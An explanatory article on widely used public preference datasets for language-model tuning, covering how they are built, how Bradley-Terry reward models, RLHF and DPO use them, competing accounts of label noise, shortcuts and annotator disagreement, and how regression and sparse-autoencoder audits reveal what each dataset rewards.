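# What widely used pairwise preference datasets reward, domain by domain

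## How preference datasets are made and what they are used for

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, in which a person or a model has marked one response as better. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn only to predict text. Developers then use preference datasets to tune them, which makes them more likely to write responses like the ones marked as better. The leading companies disclose little about the comparisons they use. Academic and open-source work relies on a fairly small number of public datasets. The best known are HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from paid workers, and UltraFeedback, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged the responses.

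In one entry from Community Alignment, a preference dataset released in 2025, a beginner asked for help building a website from scratch. One response advised starting with the site's purpose and scope, including its content and audience. The other began with the environmental impact of an online presence and recommended a hosting service that runs on renewable energy. The annotator, the person who judges the pair, preferred the advice about purpose and scope. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this entry among several in which the response about sustainability lost.

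The dataset stores each comparison as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) notes that every dataset of this type has at least these parts. The reason for the choice is usually missing. A human reader can guess that the response mentioning green hosting was rejected because nobody had asked about it, but a model is trained only on the pair, and "does not mention the environment" separates these two responses just as well as "answers the question" does.

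### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva and colleagues write the making of a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses)

Whoever builds a dataset has to settle each factor, and the public datasets settle them very differently.

Preference labels can cover only the domains, or kinds of request, that appear in the prompts. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the helpful half, they asked for assistance with any text-based task. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, including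 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website, type whatever prompts they like (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

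The choice of responses limits which preferences a dataset can record. If both responses in every pair are polite, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer politeness. HH-RLHF's responses come from Anthropic's own family of models, and both responses in a pair often come from the same model. Shen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts and found that HH-RLHF's pairs were much more alike than UltraFeedback's. To get more varied responses for UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues drew four models for each prompt from a pool of 17. The pool included large and small versions of the same model family, so that one writing style would appear at several levels of quality and annotators would be less likely to mistake style for quality.

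Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment started conversations guided by their values, so comparing the two shows how much the way responses are generated can shape a dataset. PRISM sends the opening prompt to up to four of 21 models and limits responses to about 50 words so that length doesn't sway the ratings. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model writes four responses with "diverse values", which differ in what they recommend but are fairly constant in style.

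Someone then judges the responses, with or without instructions. In the helpful half of HH-RLHF, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmless half they picked the *more harmful* one, so training a model to be harmless requires treating the worker's pick as the rejected response. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. They dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. The interface also continued each conversation from the response the worker had picked, so helpful conversations tended to improve and harmful ones to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless.

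Other datasets have no comparable instruction. Stanford Human Preferences pairs two comments under the same Reddit post and counts the one with more votes as preferred, although the voters were never asked to compare the two. Chatbot Arena shows a visitor responses from two anonymous models and asks which is better, with options for a tie and for "both are bad". PRISM participants rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers who need pairs have to construct them, as Movva and colleagues did by pairing the best-rated response with the worst-rated. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, labels helpfulness and safety separately. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which researchers can use to rank the responses and form pairs. After this processing the datasets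 look the same, even though "chosen" may mean that a paid worker found a response more useful, that Reddit users upvoted it or that GPT-4 gave it a 5.

### The main public datasets

The table shows how the most prominent datasets were made. Its counts for Stanford Human Preferences and PKU-SafeRLHF come from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) and exclude entries filtered out as low-quality. For Stanford Human Preferences, which is drawn from Reddit, the count includes at most five pairs per post.

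| Dataset | Date | Size | Prompts | Responses | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 118,000 helpful and 44,000 harmless comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models, mostly of 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2022 | 93,301 pairs after filtering | Posts in 18 Reddit forums | Reddit comments | Reddit voters |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | Six existing collections | Four of 17 models per prompt | GPT-4 |
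| PKU-SafeRLHF (30K release) | 2023 | 26,874 pairs after filtering | Questions, many of them about harmful acts | Open-source chatbots | People |
| Chatbot Arena | From 2023 | About 240,000 votes by January 2024; later releases named 100K and 140K | Visitors to the website | More than 50 models by January 2024 | The same visitors |
| PRISM | Late 2023 | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated responses | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | 21 models | The same participants |
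| HelpSteer 2 | 2024 | About 10,000 pairs | Mostly ShareGPT | Several models | People |
| Tulu 3 mixture (for the 8-billion-parameter model) | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs | Many public collections | Many models, including the one in training | Mostly GPT-4o |
| HelpSteer 3 | 2025 | Over 40,000 pairs | General, science, coding and multilingual requests | Several models | People |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Participants | One model, four responses per prompt | Participants in five countries |

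Several of the older datasets remain in use. Movva and colleagues chose HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, the Tulu 3 mixture and the two later Arena releases for their 2025 analysis because they are widely used. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example*, a tutorial for the training service the company launched in October 2025, trains its preference model on Anthropic's comparisons. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user xiaoqingsun004 offers *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, a version of Olmo 3 (an open model from late 2025) tuned on part of HH-RLHF's helpful half.

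This is evidence of use in research and teaching, but it does not establish that any leading commercial model is still trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses come from models that are now very old. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA built HelpSteer 2 partly because they thought HH-RLHF and the first HelpSteer needed updating as models improved. Another reason was legal, since model providers restrict the commercial use of preference data derived from proprietary models such as GPT-4.

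### From labels to scores

To train on labels, developers need a rule that connects a choice between two responses to a score for each one. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

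P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose the advice about the website's purpose has a score of 1.5 and the advice about green hosting has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, and an annotator should choose the advice about purpose about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

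This is quite a strong assumption. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the score differences add up to 2, and A has to beat C 88 percent of the time. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also cannot distinguish a crowd in which 73 percent always want A and 27 percent always want B from one in which everyone chooses A 73 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues defend the model as a useful approximation that may not capture the full complexity of human preference. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that it is useful. They compared the probabilities implied by their trained scorers with workers' actual choices, and the two agreed very well on helpfulness data and slightly less well on the mixture of helpful and harmless data. Chiang and colleagues use the same formula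 to rank chatbots, giving a score to each chatbot instead of each response.

### From scores to a tuned model

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output a score in place of text. They swap its last layer for one that produces a single number and train it on preference pairs to minimize

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the dataset. With the scores above, the website pair contributes a loss of 0.31. Had the annotator preferred green hosting, the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed much harder to change them. Nothing in this expression refers to helpfulness or truth. Any feature of the text that tells chosen from rejected responses lowers the loss, whether or not the annotators had it in mind.

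The reward model then helps to train the policy, the language model that will actually talk to users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Together with the collection of labels from people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left to itself it would chase high scores anywhere, including in kinds of text for which the reward model never saw a comparison, and Bai and colleagues did observe serious failures when training pushed scores far up. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

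average score − η × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the starting model. A higher η penalizes this divergence more, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model and limits how far it can change to increase its reward model score.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. In place of a score it uses the change in a response's probability since the start of training. Its loss for one pair is

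−log σ(η log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − η log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. Say the policy has become twice as likely to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one. The two logarithms are then 0.69 and −0.69. With η at 0.1, the value that Dong and colleagues used, the difference comes to 0.14, and the implied probability of the recorded choice is only 53 percent. Training still has a long way to push. If optimization were perfect, DPO would arrive at the same policy as the two-stage method, and it needs less computing power and less adjustment. That has made it popular in open-source work.

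Public preference pairs can also influence a model's output indirectly, through a reward model. Cui and colleagues had a chatbot write several responses and used a reward model to pick the best, which changes what users see without changing the chatbot. Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on public datasets and then used it in place of annotators. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst for each prompt became a new pair for DPO. No person compared these responses, but whatever the original labels favored could carry over to them.

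### Why developers mix datasets

Most developers who train on public preference data combine several datasets, mainly because each one is narrow. PKU-SafeRLHF is of little use for mathematics, and Reddit comments are a poor source for learning how an assistant should refuse. The clearest case is HH-RLHF, where Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one half of the dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both halves could learn to favor help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal of harmful requests.

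Dong and colleagues compared a reward model trained on four sources (HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback and a set of summaries) with one trained on ten datasets that included more code, mathematics and safety data. On RewardBench, a test in which one response of each pair is known to be better, the second model scored 88 percent on safety, compared with 55 percent for the first, and 86 percent on reasoning, compared with 62. The second model also started from a newer language model, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the broader mixture.

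Cui and colleagues' reward model agreed with human choices 66.8 percent of the time on average when they trained it on UltraFeedback alone, and 71.0 percent when they added the Reddit data, the summaries and the helpful half of HH-RLHF. But three of the four test sets in that average come from the datasets they added. On the fourth, a set of web-based answers that they kept out of training, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning what the annotators of the added datasets tend to choose.

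When datasets are combined, their sizes can also determine the balance of the mixture without anyone choosing it. Dong and colleagues' ten datasets hold about 849,000 pairs, of which UltraFeedback supplies 40 percent and PKU-SafeRLHF 3 percent. OpenAI's models labelled roughly two-thirds of the pairs. In tests by Shen and colleagues, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and they conclude that relevance to the task matters more than volume. Datasets in a mixture can also reward opposite things. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help a response win among Reddit users but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on both gets contradictory labels on jokes, and the standard loss doesn't account for which group a label came from.

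## Four views of what a preference label measures

What a developer should do about contradictory labels depends on what the labels measure. In the example of the beginner who wanted help building a website, a second annotator might have preferred the response about green hosting for any of four reasons. They may have misread a response or clicked the wrong button. They may have chosen the hosting response because it was longer and looked more thorough. They may care about the environment and would choose the same response tomorrow. Or they may have had no real opinion about website advice but had to pick something, and might pick the other response next time.

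Researchers have based a view of preference data on each of these explanations. All four can be true of different labels in the same dataset, so researchers mostly disagree about which ones matter enough to act on. But the remedies conflict, because one developer would correct a label as an error where another would see it as a record of a minority's taste.

### Random error

The simplest view is that one response is better, annotators usually notice, and their mistakes are random. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly, describing human choices as noisy signs of underlying truths.

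HH-RLHF depends on something similar. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing instead of selecting workers by the accuracy of their labels, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. When they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

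Agreement this close to the 50 percent that coin tosses would give can still come from workers who are usually right. If workers and researchers each make independent mistakes on a quarter of the pairs, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent. A model trained on many such workers' choices could do better than any one of them, and there is a little evidence that this happened. On about 320 pairs, the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. Accuracy also kept rising as Bai and colleagues added comparisons.

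The argument behind this optimism is easy to write down. Let P be the probability that an annotator who makes no errors would choose response A, and let e be the probability that a label flips. The dataset records a win for A if the annotator favors A and the label doesn't flip, or favors B and it does:

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

With P = 0.7 and e = 0.25, this gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.6, so A still wins. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

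recorded probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

Flipped labels shrink response A's lead over an even split, but they can't reverse it as long as the flip rate e is below one half. In this example, the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so a developer needs between four and five times as many labels to be equally sure which response is ahead.

Label noise does distort the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.7 means a score difference of 0.85, while 0.6 means only 0.41. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same formula for DPO and concludes that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because the learned probabilities move away from the true ones in proportion to e. This is a fairly mild problem for a developer who mainly wants better responses to score higher. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions,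 but the same scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

If this view is right, developers should collect more labels and find the wrong ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the models' score differences for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favored the rejected response, even though all ten models had trained on the opposite label. The researchers treat these labels as probably wrong. New reward models trained only on the most suspicious 20 percent of pairs did worse than guessing on held-out labels, and reversing those labels made them useful for training. For pairs with an average near zero, the researchers recommend label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain so that training doesn't push the scores too far apart. *Two Minds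 Better Than One* (2025) also found that a reward model trained on a selected subset of HH-RLHF led to a better policy than one trained on all of it.

A vote among ten models can't catch every error, because all ten learned from the same annotators. If those annotators usually favored longer responses, the models would learn to do so too. The vote might then mark as errors the labels where an annotator had correctly chosen a short response.

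### Errors that do not average out

The derivation assumes that e is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that e rises to 0.6 whenever the better response is the shorter one. With P = 0.7, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, so the worse response wins more often than not. Collecting more labels would estimate the 0.46 more precisely without correcting the error.

Annotators can reverse the order of two responses without an error rate of 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. Suppose they judge carefully on 70 percent of pairs and pick the longer response on the other 30 percent. If the better response wins 70 percent of careful judgments, then a better but shorter response wins 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the time overall. This habit changes only 21 percent of the labels on such pairs, fewer than the random flips did in the earlier example, but it reverses the order because every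 changed label favors the longer response.

Error rates that differ between domains cause another problem. Suppose e is 0.1 for everyday advice and 0.45 for medical questions. A response with P = 0.7 then wins 66 percent of the time in everyday advice and 52 percent in medicine. The ranking stays the same in both domains, but the medical labels contain very little information. A reward model trained on the mixture will learn mostly from everyday advice, and if a confident tone wins there, the model may also reward it in medical answers.

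*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction in its simulations, which test random label flips separately from flips that depend on the responses' features. If flips are random and the features follow a normal distribution, DPO still learns the right relative weight for each feature. Methods designed to resist noise can then improve the size of the scores, but the relative weights need no correction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried traditional methods for learning from noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preference data, because those methods typically treat errors as independent of the example.

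### Shortcuts

It takes less work to notice that an answer is long, neatly formatted and confidently worded than to check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators look for ways to make the task easier and so rely on what is easy to see. In their study, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of model outputs by whatever criteria seemed important, and another group marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

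The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. Judging by the researchers' own annotations of a subset, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive text. This is better evidence than a correlation between tone and ratings, because the researchers varied the tone themselves. But it relies on their judgment of what counted as an error, which they acknowledge was not strictly unbiased.

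For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, though a made-up address is easy to catch.

If shortcuts drive many labels, adding a surface feature should help a response even when its content stays the same, and the effect should be largest where quality is hard to judge. Reward models may also rely on the shortcut more than the annotators did. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer outputs accounted for most of the gain in reward in two of three settings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses with one added feature at a time: padding, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then compared the choices of reward models with those of people.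 The reward models favored jargon and vague claims much more than people did.

The remedy is to remove the correlation between the feature and the label. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the longer response won no more often than the shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. Where neither response had the feature, they asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten one.

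Both methods require a decision about how much of the feature people want. Singhal and colleagues concede that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction brought reward models closer to people's preferences on jargon, vagueness and length, but moved them slightly further away on lists and agreement with the user. The models had not been overvaluing lists or agreement, so the training pushed them too far.

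### Real differences between people and situations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two preference datasets with several annotators per pair. They attribute most of the disagreements to personal taste or unclear prompts, and a smaller share to error. In one example, annotators compared a 356-word and a 53-word response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and disagreed about which response was better. Either choice can be right, depending on whether someone wants a buying guide or a quick answer.

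Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to record such differences. In a survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, but they were much more divided on whether it mattered that a model reflected their values. Their ratings also depended on the topic. The open model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 did the reverse. Participants in the United States ranked Google's palm-2 four places lower than the whole sample did. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found rankings from only 100 people quite noisy. But even the most popular model in the representative US sample would be a participant's top choice only 45 percent of the time when shown beside three random others.

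Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what happens when a reward model ignores these differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention or omit the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To put numbers on it, suppose four applicants in five are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the fifth gains 10. Mentioning the grant then gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per applicant. But responses that mention it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score responses that omit it higher.

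This example contains no labeling errors to remove. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The ranking depends largely on how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

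Standard training does get the order right if the variation around each response's average value is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. This is much like requiring a constant e in the label-flip formula, since the noise must not depend on the response. Tastes rarely meet this condition, because people may differ widely about a political joke and hardly at all about a recipe for boiled eggs.

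On this view, developers should keep the disagreement in the data and model it. Zhang and colleagues train on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote, and their reward models predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar method, and tested whether it could detect hidden context in HH-RLHF. When they trained on each half of the data separately, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in estimated value for the helpful half and 77 percent for the harmless half. When they trained on the combined data, without indicating which instruction the workers had followed, the text accounted for only 53 percent.

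When people disagree, a developer can give them different responses or look for one that few of them strongly dislike, but the labels don't determine which approach is right. Kirk and colleagues add that some preferences go against the interests of the people who hold them, or of others.

### No settled preference

Modeling each annotator separately helps only if annotators have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect stable preferences, and that researchers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. Experiments have also shown that people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it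 has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each with its own remedy. Some annotators answer only because the task requires it, for example when rating a routine greeting, and developers should drop these labels or give them less weight. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers cautiously. A third type comes from failures of the task, such as an annotator not reading the response, and developers should fix the task or screen annotators. The fourth type, genuine preferences, is the only one that should go into training unchanged, with separate modeling where people differ.

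To tell these types apart, researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options or compare answers to related items. These checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and another always takes it to mean "informative", both will answer consistently. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, though clearer instructions might remove it.

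Bai and colleagues' 63 percent agreement is also compatible with this view. Two people who share firm preferences on 26 percent of pairs and toss coins on the rest would agree about 63 percent of the time. So would two careful people who each make random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, often gave clearly different scores to the same or very similar material. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate content as less harmful, which is hard to explain by random error alone.

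One reply is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices. Someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions formed on the spot, but not for labels with no preference behind them or choices that depend on the wording or order of the options. They also accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels by consistency improves reward models.

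Their evidence is also less direct for pairwise labels because it comes from ratings on a scale. A response's rating can change from 60 to 80 and still be higher than its rival's both times. In the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so the corresponding test for a dataset like HH-RLHF would require new labels.

### Where the views part

The most direct way to separate taste from noise is to have annotators judge the same pairs more than once. If labels record real differences in taste, each annotator should mostly agree with their own earlier choices while disagreeing with other people's. If labels record random error or no preference at all, annotators should often contradict themselves. But repetition won't expose a shortcut such as picking the longer response, because an annotator who uses it today will probably use it again next week.

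To identify shortcuts, researchers have to find out whether people want length, or any other surface feature, for its own sake. They can pad a response without adding information and see whether it still wins, especially when annotators have time to read closely. If the preference persists under close reading, it looks like taste, but if it disappears, it was probably a shortcut and the developer has good reason to correct for it.

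Code, mathematics and medicine also help test these views, because many answers there are right or wrong whatever the annotator thinks. If annotators err at random less than half the time, correct answers should still beat wrong ones overall, but by a smaller margin. If annotators rely on shortcuts, correct answers should lose in particular cases, such as when the wrong answer is longer or more assertive. Differences in taste can explain disagreement about how simple an explanation should be, but not a preference for a program that doesn't run.

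The views also imply different patterns across domains. If labeling error is purely random, the same qualities should be preferred in every domain, but by smaller margins where judging is harder. If preferences depend on the situation, a feature can help in one domain and hurt in another. Jokes, for example, help on Reddit and hurt in HH-RLHF, though this comparison is suggestive at best because the two datasets have different annotators, prompts and responses. If many people lack settled preferences, labels should be least stable on value-laden questions and on exchanges too trivial to have an opinion about.

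Developers care most about whether correcting the labels improves the trained model. Movva and colleagues report gains both from relabeling harmful examples in Chatbot Arena data and from learning personal weights for annotators in Community Alignment, so different remedies can work on different datasets. But a reward model that stops favoring long answers may score worse on a test set labeled by the same annotators, because it no longer predicts their mistakes. To tell whether the correction helped, researchers need a test that doesn't share the annotators' bias, such as running the code or asking experts to check the facts.

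## How an audit works out what a dataset rewards

To test the four views, researchers need to know which features of a response are associated with winning. Reading pairs one at a time rarely shows which ones, because two responses usually differ in several ways at once, as the two pieces of website advice did. Over thousands of pairs, the features occur in different combinations, so a regression can estimate how well each one predicts the label.

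### The basic regression

The simplest audit is a Bradley-Terry model with a score that anyone can read. Instead of training a large neural network to produce the score, the auditor adds up a few named features, each multiplied by a coefficient. With one feature and length, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × d + γ × ℓ)

For bulleted lists, d is 1 when only A has one, −1 when only B has one, and 0 otherwise. The difference in length is ℓ. Logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that make the recorded labels most probable.

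The formula includes length because many other features tend to come with it. Suppose exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs has a list, and it is the longer response in 800 of them. The annotators ignore lists and pick the longer response 60 percent of the time. Responses with lists then win 480 of the 800 pairs and 80 of the other 200, or 56 percent overall. From that count alone, annotators would seem to like lists. When the regression includes length, the coefficient for lists is zero.

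Holding length fixed can also remove too much. If annotators want detail, and detail takes words, some of the credit for detail goes to length. The coefficient for detail then measures how annotators judge detail that doesn't make a response longer, which isn't quite the same preference.

The logistic function turns a coefficient into a win rate. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.39 for length in votes from Chatbot Arena. A response that is one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, and otherwise identical should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.39), or about 60 percent of the time. The same coefficient adds less when a response is already likely to win, raising a win rate of 50 percent to 60 but a win rate of 90 percent only to 93.

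Movva and colleagues report a different quantity, the win-rate change, which is response A's chance of winning when A has more of a feature minus A's chance when response B has more of it. If responses with more of the feature win 60 percent of the time, those chances are 60 and 40 percent, and the win-rate change is +20 points. A reported change of +14 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 57 percent of the time, or about 7 points above an even chance.

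### Testing whether a preference depends on the domain

Both responses answer the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the formula. A domain can affect the choice only by changing how much a feature counts. To measure that, the auditor adds an interaction, a term that multiplies the feature by the domain:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × d + δ × d × g + γ × ℓ)

Here g is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for all others. The coefficient for lists is β outside coding and β + δ in coding. If β is 0.4 and δ is −0.6, a response with a list wins 60 percent of the time outside coding and 45 percent in coding.

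The auditor then fits the regression with and without δ and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would. Running a separate regression for each domain and comparing which results are statistically significant isn't enough. Lists might have a significant effect in everyday advice but not in coding only because the dataset contains few coding pairs.

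Movva and colleagues ran this test on Community Alignment with groups of annotators in place of domains. They found, for example, that the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with annotators' politics. But their regression uses the same length coefficient for every group. If one group likes long responses more than another does, part of that difference could appear as a difference in preference for a feature common in long responses. The same could happen in a comparison of domains, and an auditor can guard against it by including an interaction between length and domain.

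Comparing whole datasets is a weaker test than looking for an interaction within one dataset, where the collection method at least stays the same. Movva and colleagues picked 12 fairly general features and had a language model mark which response showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The contrast between Reddit and HH-RLHF on jokes comes from this comparison, which can't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of how each dataset was made.

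### Finding features that nobody listed

A regression can only test the features researchers include, and few would think to include "recommends green hosting to people who want a website". Movva and colleagues therefore extract features from the responses first, then run the regression.

The audit first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a numerical record of how the two differ. This record contains useful information, but its individual numbers don't correspond to anything a person could name.

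A sparse autoencoder makes this record readable. This small neural network compresses each difference into 32 features and learns to reconstruct the difference from them. Training allows only about four features to be nonzero for a typical pair, which pushes each feature toward representing one recurring contrast, such as lists against paragraphs. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

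Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, with 32 features as a compromise. With 128 features, the autoencoder for Community Alignment found 72 distinct contrasts instead of 24, but across the datasets the extra features were more redundant and did not improve predictions of the labels.

To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses narrative prose, not lists". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and they drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance. On average, they keep 19.6 of the 32 features. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal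 components, a standard way to summarize data, they kept only 4.9.

The last step is the regression:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. They fit it for one feature at a time, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same preference. As a check, they also entered the ten strongest features of a dataset together. Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 features still predicted the label.

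### How much the features explain

If the features capture what annotators respond to, they should predict choices nearly as well as a reward model does. Movva and colleagues compare the two by AUC, the chance that a random pair that response A won gets a higher prediction for A than a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features average 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

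| Dataset | Features with a reliable description | Of these, features that predict the label | AUC of the features | AUC of a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 |

The average hides a large gap between datasets. The features achieve 93 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Chatbot Arena but only 30 percent in HH-RLHF. The list therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

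Much of that information is lost before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the full embeddings of HH-RLHF's responses reaches an AUC of only 0.647. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raises it to 0.674, which suggests that part of the missing information is how well a response fits the request. The patterns the audit finds in HH-RLHF can still be real, but they are not a full account of what its workers wanted.

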